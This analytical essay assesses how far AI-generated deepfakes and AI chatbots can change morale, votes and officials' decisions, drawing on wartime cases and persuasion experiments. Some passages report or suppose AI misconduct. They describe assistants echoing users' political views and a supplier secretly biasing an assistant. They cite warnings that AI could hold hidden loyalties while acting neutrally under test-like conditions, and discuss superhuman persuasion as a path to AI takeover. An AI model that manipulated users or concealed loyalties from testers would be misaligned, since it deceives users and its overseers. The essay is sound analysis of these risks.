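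The Ukrainian government had already warned on 2 March that Russia might fake a surrender by Zelensky, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. When the video appeared, Zelensky answered the same day on his Telegram channel, writing "we are at home and defending", in a translation by Logically, a company that tracks disinformation. Meta removed the video from its platforms. The fake was also crude, with Zelensky's head placed on a pale, motionless body. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told Fortune (2022) that it "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast", but warned that later fakes might be better made.

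Ukraine's army kept fighting, and these reports include no account of a unit surrendering because of the video and no count of how many soldiers saw it or hesitated. The video's poor quality, the warning and the quick reply all worked against the hackers, so we can't tell from this case whether a convincing fake would have succeeded.

### False news of defeat in Ukraine

Fakes about Ukrainian defeat have continued. In August 2026, pro-Russian Telegram channels posted deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Even if each view came from a different person in government-held Ukraine, that would be roughly 0.4% of the population there, and many viewers of such channels are probably Russians or already sympathetic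 to Russia. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* describes other videos that showed soldiers of Ukraine's 81st Brigade raising a Russian flag. Another video showed a sobbing 23-year-old conscript who did not want to die. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) found that he was AI-generated and had appeared online since 2025.

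Ukrainians' readiness to endure the war rose during 2025 and fell in late November 2026. Fakes circulated in both periods, but the polls did not record who had seen them, so we can't tell from the polls whether the fakes contributed to the fall.

The clearest effects on military conduct have been on the Russian side. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, describes a growing number of AI-made videos that falsely present places as Russian-held. Russian military units make some of these videos, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). One regiment commander reportedly lost his post for presenting manipulated videos as proof of advances that never happened (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian regiment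 commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*, 2026).

A pro-war Russian blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War (2026) explained why such false claims endanger Russia, whether or not they involve AI. Commanders can't call for strikes on a town they claim to hold, and neighbouring units may plan operations around a false map. An army misinformed in this way may fight badly without having lost the will to fight.

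### Calls for revolt in Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries fought for twelve days. European fact-checkers published 1,502 articles that month, 212 of them about the war, according to EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 49* (2025). *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, describes AI-made scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv and of Israeli F-35 fighters that Iran had supposedly shot down. Iranian state media spread many of these scenes, so Iranians were an important part of the audience, and the scenes were probably meant to raise their morale. State television did not withdraw its F-35 claim until 10 July.

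The best-documented attempt to change what people did came from the other side, through a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the network in *We Say You Want a Revolution* and think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it.

On 23 June, from 11:17 to 12:18, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. At 12:05, one of the accounts posted an AI-made video of an explosion at the prison gate, which several international news outlets took to be real. From 12:36, the network told residents that the area was safe and that they should free the prisoners. Tehranis did not storm the prison. Most of these posts got very few views, though one reached 46,000 views and 3,500 likes.

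The video reached a large audience and fooled journalists, but the appeal that followed failed. One reason may be that few people in Tehran saw it. Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout by 18 June and only partly lifted it on 21 June, and some of the 46,000 views probably came from abroad. The posts also asked unarmed people to walk to a building that aircraft had just bombed, in a city the government still controlled. Soviet leaflets that told German soldiers to overthrow Hitler had the same weakness.

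The network also tried to spread fear. Two days into the war it told Iranians to withdraw their cash and posted at least two apparently AI-made images or videos of crowds at banks. Fittarelli and colleagues don't report whether withdrawals rose. Even if withdrawals did rise, the bombing and shortages would make it hard to isolate the effect of the posts.

Cutting people off from information did not necessarily make them panic. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) quotes a man in a district of Tehran where Israeli strikes had killed a young poet and her family days earlier. He said that Israel had "nothing to do with us". During the information blackout he had relied mainly on state news, which played down the damage, and he felt safer than he was.

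### Israeli morale during the war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. BBC Verify found that AI-made war footage and satellite images drew hundreds of millions of views, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. Brookings, an American think tank, analysed the notes that X users attach to posts they consider misleading. It found that 7–8% of these notes mentioned AI in early 2026, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election. Some of those notes may have been wrong, since people also call real footage fake.

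In the second week of the war, a rumour spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, was dead. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026). That count presumably includes posts by people who were denying the rumour or joking about it.

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv polled Israelis at the start of the war and again while the rumour was at its height. INSS's *Findings of a Flash Survey* gives both sets of results:

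| Share of Israelis who | 1–2 March 2026 | 15–16 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the strikes on Iran | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| Wanted to fight until Iran's regime collapsed | 63% | 54% |
| Thought the war would significantly harm the regime | 69% | 58% |
| Thought civilians could cope for more than a month | 29% | 47% |

The last figure rose by 18 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen if the rumour and the fake footage had badly damaged morale. Part of the rise may have come from people noticing that they had already coped for two weeks. Israelis did become less hopeful about what the war would achieve, and this continued. The share of Jewish Israelis who strongly supported the war fell from 74% in early March to 50% by 22–26 March, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israeli Voice Index*, though the last poll asked about support for continuing the war. Real events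 could explain the decline, since 56% of Jewish respondents thought Iran had held out better than the war's planners expected. Even so, 61% of Israelis opposed the ceasefire in April, according to *Findings of the National Security Survey* (Deitch, Shafran Gittleman and colleagues, 2026).

The published results don't compare people who saw the fakes with people who did not. They make a collapse in morale very unlikely, but they could miss an effect of a few points.

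### Doubt about genuine footage

Netanyahu struggled to prove that he was alive. After he gave a televised briefing on 12 March, social media users claimed that it showed one of his hands with six fingers, a common error in AI images. He then posted a video from a café on 15 March, one of himself among members of the public on 16 March, and one with the American ambassador on 17 March. Some viewers also rejected the videos from 15 and 16 March, and X's chatbot, Grok, labelled genuine videos of him as deepfakes.

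People had begun to doubt real footage long before this. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) studied tweets about deepfakes from the first months of the war in Ukraine. Much of the misinformation in them came from people who called real footage fake. Experts can also disagree about whether footage is real. Alimardani and Gregory describe a video of an Israeli strike on a Tehran street in June 2025. Everyone agreed that the strike had happened, but some specialists found signs of AI in the video, while others, including BBC Verify, found no conclusive evidence of fakery.

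Sudan provides rare figures on what people believed. After war broke out there in 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him were fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking group. Of 378 people who had since seen a video of him, 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Some of them may have suspected a lookalike or a twin rather than AI, because there were rumours of those too. A third of a larger group said that news of his death had made them happy, so the false belief probably raised some people's morale.

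Doubt can therefore protect morale as well as damage it. People who want to keep fighting can dismiss real evidence of defeat, much as Herz's German prisoners dismissed genuine photographs of Allied prison camps. Doubt becomes dangerous when people need to recognise a real leader or a real order.

### Distrust between groups and threats to families

In another Sudanese fake, a recording from March 2024, the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. The recording could have turned civilians against the army. Mohamed examined 106 of the most-liked comments on a post that shared it. About 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust.

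Only 10% of the reasons commenters gave for distrusting the post concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who had posted it. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording as real but rejected the accusation and went on supporting Burhan, for example by arguing that the army had good military reasons for what he described. The most-liked comments on one post are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they show that people can believe a fake recording without changing their loyalties.

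Threats to named people are closer to coercion than to persuasion. The Washington Post reported that during the June 2025 war an Israeli operative phoned an Iranian general and told him to flee with his wife and child within 12 hours or be killed. The threat was believable because Israel had just killed other commanders. AI could let an attacker make many more of these calls, or imitate a relative's voice, but the attacker could carry out only a few of the threats. There is too little evidence to estimate how many people would obey them.

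### A false message during a real collapse

Zelensky could answer the fake because he was alive, in Kyiv and in control of his own channels. His soldiers could also see that the units around them were still fighting. A false message is more dangerous when a defence is giving way, because people must decide within minutes or hours and the person who could deny it may be out of contact.

The historian Robert Doughty describes such a panic in *The Breaking Point*. On 13 May 1940, German infantry crossed the River Meuse at Sedan after a day of heavy bombing. That evening, a false report circulated that German tanks had reached Bulson, a village behind the front. French gunners fled, and the panic spread through much of the 55th Infantry Division, although no German tank had yet crossed the river.

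The situation matters so much because it affects what a soldier already believes when a message arrives. Suppose he gets a message that the line has broken, and such messages are four times as likely to arrive when it has broken as when it hasn't. If he previously put the chance of a breakthrough at 2%, the message should raise it to about 8%, and he will probably stay. If he put it at 40%, because he has seen other units retreating, the same message should raise it to about 73%. The numbers are invented, but any only moderately believable message will work this way.

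A soldier who expects his neighbours to run has reason to run first, and when he does, they have more reason to follow. A message can therefore work by changing what soldiers expect each other to do, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of the war or the government. The effect also doesn't have to last. AI's effect on policy opinions mostly fades within months, but believing a false report for an hour could be enough to make soldiers abandon a position. Demoralising a population that is holding out is much harder, because people have weeks to check what they hear and would have to stay demoralised for a long time.

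The Evin video shows that a state can time AI material to coincide with its own attack. The bombing made the video more believable, much as bombing made BBC broadcasts more effective in wartime Germany. But Iran's government was not collapsing in June 2025, so the episode did not test the more dangerous case, in which AI speeds up a collapse already under way. The argument that this could happen still depends on reasoning and on older panics like the one at Sedan.

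A false message also needs communications that work well enough to deliver it but badly enough to prevent a denial, and a blackout like Iran's would block both. Soldiers who have seen many fakes may ignore the message. In the calculation above, if it is just as likely to arrive when the line is holding as when it isn't, the soldier's estimate should stay at 40%. But he may also ignore a genuine order to stand firm. If a unit was about to flee anyway, the fake would only make it leave sooner, though a few hours could matter if reinforcements were close.

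### What polls and desertion records could show

Wartime pollsters could learn more by asking people whether they had seen a particular fake, whether they believed it, and how long they were ready to endure the war. Ideally they would question the same people before and after the fake appeared. They should also ask about an invented fake that never circulated, because some people will wrongly remember seeing it. Discouraged people may be more likely to follow enemy channels, so the best comparison would use chance differences in exposure, such as those caused by local mobile network failures.

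Polls taken two weeks apart can't detect a panic that lasts an afternoon, but desertion records might. An army that knew when a false message had reached each unit could compare absences over the following days with those in units that had not received it. The units would have to be under similar pressure, because an enemy will aim such messages at troops who are already wavering. Armies have good reason to keep these records secret, and they may stop recording absences in a real collapse.

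## Whether the lessons of the past apply to AI

We can set out the case for expecting little from AI persuasion as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The largest past efforts to break or win over populations changed most people's conduct very little.
2. Scarce attention, settled beliefs, group ties, coercion and rival messages held those efforts back.
3. AI leaves these limits in place.
4. So we should expect AI to shift populations only slightly.

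Whether the past limits on persuasion also apply to AI depends on where those limits lie. Most of them are in the audience and its circumstances: how much time people give to politics, what they already think, whom they listen to, and what would happen to them if they acted. A persuader can't remove these limits by writing better messages. This is a stronger reason to doubt the worries about AI than the fact that Douhet was wrong about bombers.

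A persuader who overcomes one limit may run into another. In the eight-week stealth experiment, hiding the arguments avoided the attention problem, but the effect was 1 percentage point instead of 21. If that is typical, AI could be the best persuader ever and still move a population by only a point or two.

The argument fails if past efforts did more than premise 1 allows, if something other than these limits held them back, or if AI removes a limit that mattered.

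### How small the past effects were

Premise 1 is true of revolts and surrenders, but too strong in general. American bombing greatly changed how South Vietnamese villagers acted, by driving them towards the Viet Cong. Propagandists also had large effects when they controlled the main channel and were backed by force, as in Rwanda and Nazi Germany. The record supports a narrower premise, that persuaders and attackers rarely got the large change they wanted when people could hear rival messages or had little chance to act.

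Bombing is also a poor analogy for AI persuasion. Unlike a chatbot, a bomb harms the people it is supposed to influence, which gives them a reason to resist. The air theorists needed civilians to defy their own government at the risk of prison or death, whereas voting is legal, secret and takes a few minutes. We can therefore infer little from civilians' failure to revolt about how hard it is to change votes. On the other hand, most people can ignore a campaign's chatbot, which nobody could do with an air raid.

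Research on campaigns deserves much more weight than the bombing record in a forecast about elections. That research also provides the best support for Premise 1, at least for contests between well-known parties over a few weeks. The bombing record is more useful for judging AI threats in wartime, and as a warning about predicting the effect of a large dose from the effect of a small one.

### Which limits the evidence shows

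Researchers have measured the attention limit directly, finding that fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advertisement offering $1 to talk to a political chatbot did so. The evidence on coercion is weaker. Historians reasonably believe that the Gestapo kept unhappy Germans from acting, but they cannot test this by comparing Nazi Germany with the same country without a secret police.

Rival messages are an intermediate case, because experiments show they can undo persuasion, but how much they matter in a real campaign is mostly inferred. An immediate correction more than reversed AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. But Kalla and Broockman showed that the small effects of campaign persuasion in American general elections can't be due to rivals cancelling each other out.

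The evidence that settled beliefs and group ties limit persuasion came mainly from comparing elections and from what prisoners told their captors. *Just the Facts* tests the idea more directly. In its second experiment, 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory reported how much it mattered to them and whether people close to them agreed with it. An AI then argued against the theory with some of them and chatted with others about unrelated topics such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale after the argument and by 1.4 after the chat.

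The AI lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the unrelated chat did among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Among the quarter of people whose friends and family most widely agreed with them, the effect was 7.3 points. Important and shared beliefs may therefore be somewhat harder to change, but the AI still weakened them. However, people reported their beliefs privately in a survey, and they might have answered differently in front of friends who shared those beliefs.

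*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests a stronger limit. Among its 336 participants, those with moderate views seemed easiest to persuade, and some with extreme views dug in when a chatbot disagreed. This finding comes from reading the conversations, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. It could hold for politics even if *Just the Facts* is right about conspiracy theories, where nearly all the good evidence is on one side.

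### Attention people already give to assistants

By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending it 18 billion messages, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026). That is about 26 messages per person a week, which is more voluntary attention than an election campaign can expect.

Little of this attention goes to politics. Zu used AI models to classify 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, including practical matters such as how a government benefit works. People asked for information, drafts and summaries far more often than they gave an opinion. The conversations came from public collections, some of which contain only exchanges that users chose to share, so the percentage among all users may differ.

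At that rate, someone who starts ten conversations a week would have about 20 with political content in a year. The average Facebook user in the 2020 advertising experiment saw 23 political advertisements in one week. But people can scroll past an advertisement, while someone who asks an assistant what a ballot measure would do wants to read the answer.

People also use assistants differently when the stakes are high. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans' political conversations with AI became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, though not much more common. Zu found no such change in other countries.

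AI has therefore made people's limited attention less of an obstacle, but mainly for whoever controls the assistant. A campaign or a foreign government still has to get people to open its messages.

### Trust, warnings and disclosed intent

People who use an assistant every day may learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. Some assistants were always right and others always wrong.

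When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable one did so 38% of the time. Participants relied on the assistants from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

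Voters rarely find out quickly whether a tax policy was a good idea. Wartime Germans could check official claims more easily, because they could see the bombers overhead. However, few people have strong feelings about physics puzzles, and they may be more guarded when an assistant talks about politics.

People may also be less guarded with an AI than with a person from the other side. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to those who held that view, when they thought the argument came from AI. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), this is probably because people see chatbots as less biased than humans and less intent on persuading them.

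Experiments in 2026 tested what happens when people lose that impression. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had a chatbot argue for British policies with 1,500 adults. Some saw the content labeled as AI-generated, and others also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a general warning on 3,208 Americans. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The table also includes the warning in *Just the Facts*.

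| What people learned beforehand | Subject | AI's persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| The content is AI-generated | British policies | No detectable change (13.1 points, against 12.6 without the label) |
| The content is AI-generated, and these are the chatbot's aim and instructions | British policies | About half (6.3 points) |
| AI can be told to persuade and may present one side | American political issues | Down 48% |
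| ChatGPT is biased against your party | Economic misconceptions | Down 28% |
| The AI will try to change your mind | Conspiracy theories | No detectable change (9.1 points, against 10.9) |

The label probably failed because 98–99% of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and this result suggests that the rule will do little to reduce persuasion. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do worked much better.

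The conspiracy experiment seems to contradict this, but it could reliably detect only a drop of more than half. The subject may also matter. A suspicious reader who checks the case against a false theory will still find it strong, but may notice that a one-sided case for a housing policy has left things out.

People can still be persuaded after a warning. The remaining effect in the British experiment was 6.3 points, close to the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved in the contest with AI, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked issues on which people were fairly easy to persuade.

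Warnings can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view that most academic economists hold. The strongest notice about bias lowered the share of people who completely reversed a misconception from 34% to 22%. People who saw this notice stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. A politician could have the same effect by accusing an accurate assistant of bias.

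AI has therefore loosened the limit that trust places on persuasion. Its opponents can tighten that limit again, but it is unclear how far they can do so over time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to a disclosure they see often, and that disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot.

### Companionship as a new kind of tie

Friends and comrades kept past audiences from being swayed, and a propagandist could not replace them. AI might weaken that limit by becoming something like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

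The same people then talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted each model's internal workings to make it colder and more formal or warmer and more personal. Compared with the colder models, the warmer ones left people about 6 points sadder, on a 0 to 100 scale, when conversations ended, and made them about 3 points more reliant on the AI. As the novelty wore off, the warmer models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. People also became more attached to a moderately warm model than to the warmest one.

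Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade about politics. Their closest evidence is about the belief that AI is conscious. After a month, people who had used the warmer models held this belief about 5 points more strongly than people who had used the colder ones. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was under 1 point and may have been zero. Repeated conversations may have changed the belief where a single one did not, or the effect of the single conversation may have faded before the researchers measured it.

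Making an assistant friendlier may not make people trust it more. In an American sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked chatbots slightly less, and trusted their competence less, when the chatbots behaved like companions. Frequent users of AI trusted chatbots more, but trust probably also leads people to use AI more. It is reasonable to worry that companionship with AI will overcome group ties, but no study has yet tested this directly.

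### Whether people hear the rivals

Several companies offer rival AI assistants, but someone who uses only one may never hear the others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) shows how much the choice of assistant can matter. The study used 7,500 conversations in which scripted users mentioned their politics and then asked about subjects such as abortion and Catalan independence. The scripts were identical apart from the user's politics.

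GPT consistently went along with the user's views. Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without agreeing with them. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Real users can't easily notice such differences because they can't see how an assistant treats other people. A market with several suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that each person hears several arguments.

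Of the limits on what persuasion can achieve, AI changes coercion the least. A citizen who fears arrest still has reason to stay at home rather than protest, even after a persuasive conversation with an AI, and a government can use AI to watch for dissent.

Premise 3 is therefore fairly accurate for a campaign that approaches people from outside, but much less so for the companies and governments that control an assistant people already use and trust. Four imagined situations show where the difference could matter.

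### One supplier favours a party

Suppose that 70% of a country's adults use the same assistant, and its supplier secretly makes it favour one party. In the last two weeks before an election, half of those users ask it about their vote, and its answers change the votes of 2% of those who ask. The party gains 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.7 percentage points. If all those votes come from its main rival, the margin between them moves by 1.4 points. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a supplier could decide a close election without noticeably changing public opinion.

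The nearest precedent is German radio after the Nazis took it over in 1933, but Fox News, with its effect of less than 1 percentage point, is a better guide for a peaceful country with other sources of news. An important difference is that an AI assistant answers each person in private, while anyone could hear these broadcasts.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a network in which 60% of users let a biased AI alter their messages. Average opinion moved towards the AI's bias, but moved less when users were stubborn. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Because the model assumes that people adjust their opinions to the messages they receive, it is better evidence of when bias would matter than of how large its effect would be.

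Scripted conversations like those in the audit could expose a crude bias, but a more careful supplier might be harder to catch. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such a system might behave neutrally whenever conditions resembled a test.

If a company's bias came to light, it would probably lose users, and the experiment on perceived bias suggests that the remaining users would be harder to persuade. A government that had banned rival assistants would have less to fear from discovery. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that controlling the leading assistants would give vast leverage to anyone seeking power. This argument is more plausible for a country without competing suppliers and news media.

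### Two sides have equal AI

Suppose an electorate is evenly split and each side's AI talks to a tenth of the other side's supporters. If both AIs persuade 15% of the people they reach, the gains cancel out.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the strongest AI. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, persuasion rates ranged from about 12% to 19% depending on the model. If one side had the best of these models and the other had the worst, the first side would gain 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.07, or 0.35 percentage points. The other side could close this gap by reaching 16% of its opponents instead of 10%. The real gap would probably be smaller, because these rates come from policy issues and AI has changed opinions of candidates much less.

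AI increased petition signatures mainly among people who already agreed, so two equally persuasive systems on opposing sides might raise turnout for both without changing the result. Each side might also gain more by attacking the other's AI than by answering its arguments. A short notice about bias removed more than a quarter of ChatGPT's persuasive effect, and such a notice is much easier to write than a good reply.

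The last weeks of American general elections are the nearest precedent, because both parties have money, skilled staff and access to the same methods. Those campaigns give reason to expect small net effects, but they involved far fewer two-way conversations than AI could hold.

### People use one system for years

The effect of years of contact depends mostly on how quickly each contribution fades. Suppose that an assistant pushes steadily in one direction and adds *a* percentage points every eight weeks, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives each following eight weeks. The total then rises towards:

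long-run effect = *a* / (1 − *r*)

The stealth experiment suggests that *a* is about 1. If a third of the effect survives, as roughly happened in AI experiments on policy opinions, the total never exceeds 1.5 points. If 90% survives, the total reaches about 7.5 points after two years and eventually approaches 10. A 90% survival rate is conceivable, because AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories had not faded after two months. But that effect came from open argument supported by strong evidence, and nobody knows whether the effects of hidden political arguments can last as long.

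The nearest past evidence comes from long-running media. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that recent studies tracking attitudes over long periods have found evidence of lasting media influence. The political scientists Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof studied one of the best natural experiments, a boycott of *The Sun*, a British tabloid hostile to the European Union (EU). Many people on Merseyside stopped buying the paper after it printed false stories about Liverpool football fans in the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Over the following decades, people there, especially those who grew up during the boycott, became more favourable to the EU than people in comparable areas.

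That pattern fits the findings on Nazi schooling, which also had its clearest effect on the young. A child who grows up with one assistant may therefore be influenced more than an adult who starts using it at 40. But the Nazi regime controlled schools, youth groups and the press, while most children with an assistant have parents, teachers and friends who disagree with it.

A long record of good answers might also make people less careful. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will usually be in people's interest to believe an advanced AI, so what matters is whether they notice the occasional wrong answer. Jones and colleagues found some support for this. After an assistant had been right four times in a row, it was still clearly persuasive when it argued for a false answer, though that test had only 24 participants.

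Hardly anyone has studied political persuasion over many conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026), one of the few attempts, records 770 Italian adults talking to AI in four sessions. This is more useful than data from a single session, but it doesn't show how AI would affect people's views over several years.

### The persuader talks to fifty officials

Suppose a committee of 50 officials opposes a proposal by 27 votes to 23. The decision would reverse if three opponents changed sides. At persuasion rates of 12–19%, an AI that talked to all 27 opponents would win over three to five of them. In a country of 50 million people, the same 27 conversations would have no visible effect.

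Those rates are probably too high for officials, who have advisers, party loyalties, public commitments and regular contact with the other side. But a persuader could spend months studying each official and try repeatedly, and the effect would only have to last until the vote. Some officials may also consult an AI assistant when they research a policy, though voters may not like that. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the strongest notice about bias became less supportive of politicians doing so.

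The leaflet that alarmed the Japanese Emperor's adviser in 1945 is the most dramatic precedent. The work of American journalists with congressional staff on home health care fraud in 1981 is closer to ordinary politics. But historians and researchers notice such cases because something changed. Most attempts to influence officials fail, and many leave no record, so we can't infer the usual success rate from these two.

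The argument from the past is weakest when the audience is a committee, because its best evidence concerns mass audiences. Two of the main limits on persuasion it relies on, scarce attention and the need to reach millions, hardly apply to a committee.

### Persuasion by offering people a good deal

AI might also persuade people by finding them something they want. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade somebody to do something is to make sure it benefits them and then show them true evidence that it does. A persuader who finds enough such deals doesn't need to lie or manipulate. This method therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and Binder expects that bound to be well above human ability once models are intelligent enough.

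His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The leader had almost no formal power, and the previous two had lost their Senate seats. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as tradeable. He arranged swaps that gave senators seats they valued more, and they owed him favours in return. He made similar deals over votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still dealt with him.

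An AI could do this for far more people than Johnson could keep track of. Each successful deal would encourage people to tell it more about what they wanted, which would help it find more deals. Binder thinks this could be dangerous even if everybody benefits from their own deal. Someone might not want the AI to become so powerful, but by refusing they would lose the whole benefit of their deal and do almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

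The wartime evidence partly supports this. The Allies' safe-conduct pass offered German soldiers a way to survive, whatever their politics. A real benefit can influence people whose settled beliefs and group ties would often lead them to resist an argument.

Binder's mechanism works only if people have something to trade, though. Senators could exchange votes, seats and money, and Johnson's position let him arrange the trades. An ordinary voter has much less to offer, and paying for votes is illegal in most countries. The argument is therefore much stronger for small groups of powerful people than for whole populations.

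Competition could further weaken an AI's influence. Rival AIs would have to offer better terms, and people could use their own AI to check whether an offer was good. Binder accepts this but doubts the competition would stay even, because an AI with a small lead could use its gains to find more deals and increase that lead. Nobody has tested whether such advantages would grow or rivals would catch up.

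### The case for superhuman persuasion

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for Forethought, makes the fullest argument for worry. Linch argues that AI's ability to persuade is now within the human range and could soon go well beyond that of the best humans. In Linch's view, superhuman persuasion would be important in many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take over. It could also be disastrous without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs while people are deciding how to handle advanced AI, or by locking in preferences that they would have rejected after more thought. Linch concludes that people should do much more to guard against it.

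Linch uses "superhuman" to mean a system substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one capable of hypnosis or irresistible arguments. He defines persuasion broadly, to include changing what people think others will do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support a coup. Expectations about what others would do helped keep Germans from revolting against Hitler and helped spread the panic at Sedan, which is the closest precedent.

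Linch's second step is the most doubtful. Humans have long depended on persuasion to survive and have children, so evolution may have left less room for improvement in it than in mathematics, which our ancestors did not need, according to a reservation published with *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. But the same writer notes that AI already does well on r/ChangeMyView. AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversation.

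There may also be a fairly low limit to how well persuasion can work, because the results depend on luck, timing and an audience that learns to resist. Apparent political genius may often be a matter of the right person at the right moment. Persuasion is also harder for an AI to practice than mathematics. A computer can check a proof at once, but it takes months to find out whether an AI has changed someone's mind for good. These are reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't show that progress will stop at the human level.

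Linch himself notes that businesses that rely on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work, well below the rate in software engineering. He also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all of AI research by itself.

We can't tell from the historical record whether a machine will surpass the best human persuaders, because all the persuaders in it were human. The record does suggest that better persuasion would add little to a campaign that reaches few people, but could be decisive when the audience is a committee or when the persuader is an assistant that most of a country consults. An early sign of such a machine would probably be sales, lobbying and fundraising firms replacing their best people with AI, which they would have every reason to do as soon as it could do better.
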